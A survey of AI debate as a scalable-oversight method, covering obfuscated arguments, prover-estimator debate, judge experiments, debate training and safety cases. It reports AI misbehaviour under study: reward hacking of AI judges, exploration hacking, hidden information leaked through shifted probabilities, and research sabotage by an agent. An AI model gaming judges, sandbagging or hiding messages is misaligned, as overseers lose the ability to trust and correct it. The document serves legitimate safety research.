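The last change works like scoring forecasts. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so. A dishonest debater who says 99.99% will look better 98% of the time, so rewarding wins would encourage exaggeration.

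### Obfuscated arguments

Even after all these changes, an honest debater could fail to find the mistake in a dishonest argument. In 2019, Beth Barnes had argued both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but when she argued the honest side, she couldn't find the mistake.

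Barnes and Christiano gave a simplified mathematical example of such an obfuscated argument. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, and a quick test shows that it has prime factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into the claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which one. Anyone who could always tell could find a factor, and RSA encryption relies on that being too hard.

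The dishonest debater can then keep splitting each range. If there is one flaw and the honest debater picks a half at random each time, the chance that the remaining range still contains the flaw after 20 splits is about one in a million. The judge will almost always end up checking a true claim.

An honest argument may have so many steps that neither debater can be certain of all of them, and a dishonest opponent can then say that there must be a mistake somewhere. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could construct, for every physics question they had studied, a misleading argument that looked much the same.

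Some researchers concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw if there were one. The argument therefore has to be either small or robust enough that a false conclusion would require many flaws. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by such arguments.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater can win with a manageable amount of work, even against an opponent that does exponentially more. The method also works when the AI's behaviour is partly random. But the debaters must write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. For a large computer program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

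### Prover-estimator debate

The next protocol, which first appeared in 2025, no longer requires the honest debater to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave Alice and Bob different jobs. Alice is the prover, who breaks the argument into parts, and Bob is the estimator, who only assigns probabilities:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
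2. Alice splits the main claim into a few subclaims whose answers determine whether it is true. She also says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of answers to the subclaims. He can say, for example, that exactly one of them is false without saying which.
4. The protocol draws one set of answers at random using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the main claim would then be true. On average, Alice gains if this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and she loses if it differs in the other direction.
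5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat the process with Bob's probability for it.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from that judgment, and in which direction.

The reward or penalty in each round is proportional to

(Alice's call) × (result − Bob's earlier probability)

where her call is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right", and the result is 1 for true and 0 for false.

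Suppose Alice says that a ten-part program works, but both debaters know that one part is faulty and neither knows which. Under the older rules, Bob would have to name the faulty part and would usually be wrong. Now he can say that the program certainly doesn't work and that each part has a 90% chance of being sound. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by challenging them.

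She then chooses a part for a person to check and says Bob's 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the part is sound, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is faulty, so her average gain is zero. She would need to know more than Bob about where the fault is to gain on average.

This protects Bob from obfuscated arguments, but it makes Alice's job harder even when she is honest. Bob can cast doubt on a correct argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims. The protocol therefore guarantees that an honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

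P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

A low ρ means that small doubts about the parts of an argument can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. The claim is false only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. If exactly a quarter were wrong, chosen at random, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being wrong and the claim would certainly be false, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten subclaims that must all be true has a ρ of 10, because if one subclaim chosen at random is wrong, each has a 10% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certainly false.

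The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so if Bob lies for several rounds, an honest Alice can recover her earlier losses when he contradicts himself or a person checks his estimate.

An honest Bob can still win on average against a dishonest Alice whose argument is unstable. The protocol therefore errs towards rejecting arguments, including some correct ones. Mathematical proofs are often unstable because one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and this protocol for less exact ones.

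The guarantee for Bob holds on average across many questions, and he may need somewhat more computation than Alice. The theorem proves only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof constructs him using the right answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar strategy. An earlier version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers who joined the project found and corrected it.

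### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) simplified the game for the same class of stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either picks a subclaim to debate further or shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether most papers on a topic support some assumption. If Alice says that two-thirds of them do, but no more than half do, then at least a quarter of the papers she counted must not support it. Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one of the papers she counted at random. But if she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption, one mistake would reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, he can object that the argument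 is too sensitive to mistakes, and Alice then loses even if all 50 papers do support the assumption.

If an argument has three levels, with each claim splitting into 99 subclaims, and ρ is 4, Bob has at least a one-in-64 chance of catching a lie in a single debate. About 190 debates would give him a 95% chance, and each debate would need one human judgment. Checking every claim at the bottom level would take 970,299 judgments.

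Li and colleagues improved on the earlier protocol. In their version, an honest Bob can catch a lie on every question, whereas the previous guarantee applied only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, while Bob's winning strategy could previously depend on Alice's in complicated ways. This change should make training more stable.

They also proved that the protocol is instance-optimal. For an argument with d levels, any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box needs at least on the order of ρ^d judgments to find a flaw, and theirs matches this bound. Researchers who want to use fewer judgments will have to assume something about how human judgments relate to one another. The result does not remove the obstacle Irving described, because some correct arguments may have no stable version.

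### Hidden aims behind a correct verdict

A debate can also end with the right verdict and still influence the judge in unwanted ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater usually has several ways to win. It can choose which true claims to make, how to order them and how to frame them, and use this freedom to pursue an aim unrelated to the question.

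In the version of doubly-efficient debate for partly random systems, one debater reports a probability in each round, and the judge overrules it only if it is wrong by more than a set tolerance. The debater can therefore shift its reports slightly to convey information about an unrelated matter without affecting who wins. Each shift reveals very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

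As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the other debater look for discrepancies that persist over several rounds. This limits how much a debater can convey through steady shifts, but it gives the judge more work, and the transcript may still carry hidden information.

All of these results assume that Alice and Bob really compete. Yudkowsky doubts that sufficiently intelligent systems would. The results also assume that the judge can reliably decide the final claim, and only experiments can show how well real judges do this.

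### Experiments with human and AI judges

Experiments before 2025 had mixed results. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had two programs argue over which digit an image showed by revealing pixels to a simple image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a story they had little time to read. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk, Julian Michael described a later study that hid the whole story from judges and hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about it. Judges did significantly better with a debate than with a single adviser, who was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports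 that his team attributed the different result to longer debates and to judges who could not see the story but could ask questions. Akbir Khan and colleagues then found that judges became more accurate as AI debaters became more persuasive, and Arnesen and colleagues found the same when they trained a model to debate. But when debaters had no hidden text to quote from, a DeepMind team found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

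In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct beliefs that people already hold. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic airliners. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in each pair, and each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

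The study included 507 people who were not experts on the topics, divided among five experiments. In each experiment, about half started with a correct general belief about their topic and half with a false one, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. They chose a statement, saw one debate or questioned a single AI adviser, and chose again. These were their results:

| Procedure | Correct before | Correct at the end |
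|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements were statistically significant only for a single judge after debate and for the two kinds of voting. Carro and colleagues tested voting by recombining the answers of people who had already judged debates. In a vote weighted by confidence, one person who is 90% confident outweighs two who are 40% and 30% confident. This works poorly unless more confident people are more likely to be right, as they were here. Among people who had seen a debate, 61.3% were correct overall, compared with 74% of those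 who were at least 75% confident.

Single judges began below the 50% that guessing would produce, so about half of their 16-point improvement only brought them up to that level. The percentages seem to correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and 92 people guessing at random would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The judges who saw a single adviser also started ten points higher, so they had less room to improve. The study is good evidence that debate can correct some mistaken beliefs, but not that it makes people reliable judges, since even the best procedure gave the wrong answer about a third of the time.

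In the human discussion groups, people's accuracy barely changed when they talked to each other after the debate, going from 63% to 62.2%.

Carro and colleagues' 2026 study built on *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which Salman Rahman and colleagues also compared judges with mainstream and sceptical beliefs. Debate worked better than a single adviser in that study too. Its human judges improved less than those in the 2026 study, but they had started with higher accuracy. Its AI judges with human-like personas were more accurate than both people and AI judges without personas. Carro and colleagues did not find a similar advantage for the AI judges to which they gave beliefs.

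### Weaker AI judges

Human judges are too slow and expensive to decide every debate in a large training run, so developers would need AI judges for most of them. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI models. When the researchers did not give the models a belief beforehand, debate had little consistent effect:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
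| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and the decline of Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most of these judges were probably trained on the relevant facts, so debate could give them little new information. That may be why debate did better in the earlier experiments, where the debaters could quote from a story the judge had never seen.

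When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or false belief about the topic, debate tended to strengthen that belief. Judges with true beliefs went from 91.4% to 93.4% correct, while those with false beliefs fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, and its overall accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%, partly because some judges with false beliefs changed their minds.

Panels of AI judges had the same weakness as Lorenz and Fritz's simulated Delphi panels. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority usually moved towards the majority, whether or not it was right. In seven-member panels that mixed different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Because both varied, it is unclear which kind of diversity helped.

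These results may not apply where developers would need debate most. The commercial judges were almost as capable as the debater, the questions required knowledge more than long reasoning, and no outside experts checked the statements. Newer models are also more capable than all the judges.

### Training with debate

Most of these experiments tested whether debate helps a judge choose between given answers. Developers also want to know whether training with debate improves a model's own answers. When a model's reward comes from an AI judge, the model can learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of solving the task, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

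Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate as a remedy for reward hacking, using maths problems with known answers. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Flash Lite as its judge. In ordinary training, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether it was correct. In debate training, the model played both Alice, who wrote the solution, and Bob, who argued that it was wrong. The judge considered each case eight times, and Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour. The researchers used the known answers only to measure progress.

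In ordinary training, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there much longer. A model trained directly on the right answers peaked at 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability may matter more than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the answers to a task can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

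With an even weaker judge, the model exploited errors sooner, but the researchers could compensate by letting Alice reply to Bob's criticism. When they prompted the model to be misaligned, it still became more accurate under both kinds of training, and its accuracy peaked higher under debate.

Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's arguments. In early trials without a limit, the critic soon learned to exploit the judge and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what it can do.

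Other 2026 studies were less encouraging. Ethan Elasky and colleagues found that debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wells's team trained debaters on easier maths problems and found that solutions became more accurate, but the debaters exploited the judge more. Kenton and colleagues note that the model in that study could already solve most of the problems, and think this is why Wells's team artificially restricted its reasoning. The two experiments also used different models and training methods, so it isn't clear which difference explains the opposite results.

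## Applying the human methods to AI debate

Whether debate between AI systems works depends partly on how well people judge arguments, and researchers can study that without any AI. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed using people as the two debaters and the judge, because the AI systems of the time could not argue in ordinary language. They suspected that debate would help judges above some threshold of ability reach better answers than they could alone, but would amplify the biases of judges below it. They called this only an intuition and did not know which side of the threshold people are on.

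"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposes testing debate with people in place of AIs. The test questions should have known answers and plausible wrong answers, and the debaters should know more than the judge, who can still check some facts. The tests should also avoid "tells" that give a human liar away. In a prototype, two people argued about whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could show the judge only one pixel. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could identify the liar by giving each debater 15 seconds to list details, because people find it hard to lie that fast. An AI might not find it hard, so the honest debater's success might not carry over to AI debates.

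Irving and Askell also tried debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In one, the layperson who was present chose the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next debate the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge chose correctly.

Researchers have since carried out part of this programme. In trials with human debaters, OpenAI found the problems of ambiguity and obfuscated arguments, and AI systems can now act as the debaters. But *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, still calls for human trials to test cross-examination, prover-estimator debate, and how much small changes in the inputs affect a debate's result.

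### Choosing which claim to examine

Debate already resembles the search for a crux, because each round follows one disputed subclaim. In published protocols such as the one by Li and colleagues, a debater chooses the subclaim. Double crux suggests asking the judge as well, though this is an inference from the human method, not a published proposal. Before the debate, the judge would estimate how probable the main answer is if each subclaim is true, and if it is false. If those two probabilities are 55% and 45% for one subclaim, and 90% and 10% for another, the debaters should argue about the second.

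Available evidence suggests that finding the decisive claim is often not enough. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 reasoning-test debates that an AI judge had decided wrongly. The judge made a logical error in 11 of them, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument.

Asking judges for their cruxes also tells the debaters which points could change the judges' minds. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) considers letting debaters gather information from the judge before they commit to an answer, and warns that the debaters could talk the judge into a harmful framing of the question. A program could reduce this risk by choosing the subclaim without showing the debaters the judge's answers.

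### Recording what depends on what

Irving and Askell suggested argument mapping as training for judges. A map could also serve as a running record of the debate, though this is again an inference. A program would add each claim to the map along with its definitions and the claims it supports. The judge could then notice a debater using a word in two senses or counting one experiment twice.

Nobody has shown that argument maps help experts reason, so the maps might not help judges. A map of a single debate would also be incomplete, because the debate follows only one path through the argument, and a contradiction on another branch would not appear on the map.

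### The debate safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses an argument map to examine whether debate would make an AI system safe. The paper's example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by producing false results. The agent would work in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours and send out a paper, and the company would then reset the data centre.

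A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system for a given purpose. The diagram of this one links claims to evidence and marks "defeaters", which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence. It has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
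3. The fraction stays small during use, because the company keeps training the agent through debate.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The conclusion depends on all four claims, as Carlsmith's depended on all six of his premises. If each claim were 80% likely given the ones before it, the argument would have a 41% chance of holding. Buhl and colleagues give no probabilities, though they say a real safety case should preferably include them.

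The first claim has the largest gap. A model might avoid certain winning arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. For example, the model might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning it. Ruling this out requires evidence that the model has not passed up large rewards, and nobody yet knows how to get that evidence reliably.

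The second claim depends on stable arguments and good human judgment. Buhl and colleagues left the evidence box for stability blank. Their protocol returns no answer to an unstable question, so instability would make it less useful but not necessarily less safe. They expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts to secure. Developers could test judges on mathematics problems with known answers, but judges who do well on those may do badly on questions nobody can check. Prover-estimator debate also lacks a safeguard against debaters who define a term differently in different subclaims.

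Human judgment affects three of the claims, though it has only one branch on the map. If the judges share a bias, the second claim fails, the continued training in the third rewards the resulting errors, and the calculation behind the fourth starts from the wrong error rate.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for justifying systems after development, whereas established safety practice is to look for hazards throughout a system's life. This objection only partly applies to the debate sketch, because Buhl and colleagues used it to choose research problems before anyone had built the system.

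### Panels of judges

Irving and Askell suggested teams of judges modelled on the Delphi method, and AISI asks whether it would help to pool judgments, weight them by confidence or discuss them first. In the simplest version, judges read the same debate and give private estimates, and a fixed rule combines them.

The experiments by Carro and colleagues support using private votes rather than discussion. When people discussed a debate, their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 out of 100, but accuracy did not improve. Although confident people were more often right, AI judges' confidence followed the beliefs the researchers gave them, so weighting AI votes by confidence could strengthen a shared error.

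Shared errors are the main weakness of panels. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models on judging whether answers were correct. The best three-member jury scored 89.61%, barely above the best single judge's 89.55%, because the strongest judges made most of the same mistakes.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might limit the damage. As Carro and colleagues describe the argument, a majority vote does not remove a bias that most jurors share. Suppose each of three jurors is wrong about 10% of claims. If their errors are unrelated, a majority will be wrong about only 2.8% of claims:

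3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If they all make the same errors, the figure stays at 10%.

The chance that a debate goes wrong may be higher than 2.8%, because a trained debater can steer towards claims the jury gets wrong. Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore consider it crucial that juries are reliable on the worst claims a debater could reach, not just on average.

Carro and colleagues' results give the proposal some support. In seven-member panels of a single AI model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%. Enlarging panels from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy, so the mix of judges seems to matter more than their number. But the debaters defended assigned statements and had no training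 in exploiting the jury, so the results provide little evidence about the worst case.

Diversity also can't supply knowledge that every juror lacks. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision, including bias, limited attention and limited expertise. A diverse jury mainly addresses bias.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the AI Security Institute, proposes a different protection: letting the debater attacking a claim overrule the human judge on a small fraction of questions. The other debater would then win only with an argument that survives that many errors. A commenter asked how anyone could set the fraction without knowing the right answers. One reply was that larger teams with more time could help estimate it. Another was to raise the fraction until the method stops making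 progress and then lower it a little, which would make the method practical but would not show that it was safe.

### Agreeing on the test beforehand

Opponents in an adversarial collaboration agree on what the question means and what would count against each side before they see any data. The idea that AI debaters should do the same is an inference, but failures in past debates support it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reports 12 judge errors on a set of general-knowledge questions, and in six of them the dishonest debater exploited an ambiguity in the question. Irving and Askell's layperson also went wrong by misreading the question.

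AI debaters that can run code could agree on an experiment, record their predictions, and let the result decide a subclaim. But a debater trained only to win will hold out for favourable wording, or for a test whose result cannot count against it. A neutral arbiter would have to write the terms, and developers would then need a reason to trust the arbiter.

### Differences between researchers and trained debaters

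The human methods rely on good faith. Double crux, for example, works because each person honestly tries to say what would change their mind. An AI debater in a zero-sum game gains nothing by naming a claim that could make it lose, so its opponent or the judge has to find that claim.

Developers can make two copies of an AI debater argue each side and then repeat the debate with the order reversed, which nobody can do with researchers. Reversing the order matters because some AI judges are very sensitive to it. Carro and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Researchers who met for one conversation could not have checked for such an effect.

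Repetition also gives a debater thousands of chances to learn what fools the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model in the ordinary way with a weak judge, its solutions began to include comments such as "The judge is convinced". A method that works for researchers who have never practised exploiting it may fail with a system trained to win.

Finally, a dialogue can end undecided, but training needs a reward. Irving and Askell would allow ties, and they thought an AI that recognises an unresolved disagreement could usually do nothing or ask people to deliberate further. This is safer than forcing a verdict. But if developers drop every question that judges can't settle, they get no training signal on the questions where they most need help.

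### A debate about hidden goals

Suppose a company asks two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, whether its current training methods will also prevent hidden goals in a model smarter than its auditors. Alice says yes and Bob says no.

They first agree that the present models passed their audits, which the judge can confirm from the records. They then argue about how much this means. After examining tests with planted goals, both accept that a pass is three times as probable if the methods will work on smarter models as it is if they won't. The judge still needs a prior:

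| Judge's credence before the audit evidence | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 25% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 96% |

Alice argues for a high prior because each new model has behaved much like the last one. Bob argues for a low prior because the arrival of humans was unlike anything other species had faced. The judge can check the facts behind both comparisons, but those facts do not determine which comparison applies to a superhuman AI. Any further argument for either comparison is more evidence that the judge needs a prior to weigh, so the judge's choice of winner mostly reflects the prior they started with.

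Alice might try to overwhelm the prior with more evidence. Five independent audits, each with a likelihood ratio of three, would have a combined ratio of 243 and raise a credence from 10% to 96%. If all five used the same tools, the last four would add very little. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of this kind of mistake, in which people combine correct research into an overconfident conclusion. An argument map could show that the audits share tools, but it could not supply the prior.

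The debate could still produce a useful conditional answer. With a ratio of three, someone needs a prior above 25% to find the claim more likely than not, and a prior of about 97% to become 99% confident. If the company requires 99% confidence before it uses the model, Alice and Bob have shown that the audits are not enough for anyone who started below 97%. The company can act on this result without deciding which of them is right.

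### A test on settled disputes

Researchers could test these transfers on past disputes whose answers are now known, such as the Olympiad bet, METR's coding trial and the resolved questions from the 2022 forecasting tournament. Experts disagreed about many of these, so the wrong answers are plausible. Neither debater would know the answer, whereas in many debate experiments the debaters can look it up. This makes the test more like a debate about future AI. The design below is a suggestion, not a published protocol:

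1. Select every question that was due by a fixed date, so that events that happened early are not overrepresented.
2. Give the debaters only documents from before the outcome, and no internet access.
3. Use models whose training data end before the outcome. For the July 2025 Olympiad, this means models trained on data from 2024 or earlier.
4. Ask each model beforehand about details that only someone who knew the outcome would know, such as how many Olympiad problems the AI systems solved. Drop any question on which it seems to know them.
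5. Recruit judges who don't know the outcome, and record their credences before and after the debate.
6. Have each model argue both sides, in both orders.
7. Compare plain debate with a single adviser, with no help at all, and with debates that add one human method at a time. Score the judges' credences with the logarithmic rule.

Disguising names and dates would be another precaution, but it could remove knowledge the debaters need, as it did for Lorenz and Fritz's simulated experts. Older models also argue worse than the ones companies would use now, so a poor result might reflect weak debaters.

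The number of available questions is a tighter limit. By the usual statistical standards, detecting an improvement in accuracy from 60% to 70% would take about 360 independent judgments for each procedure. Many judges can read the same debate, but their answers are not independent if it misleads them in the same way. The tournament had only 38 resolved questions by 2025, and several concerned the same trend in AI.

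Researchers could add questions that are still open, such as the cruxes from the 2023 adversarial collaboration that resolve in 2030. They would run the debates now, store the judges' credences and score them when the questions resolve. This would let them use the newest models, because no debater could have seen the outcome.
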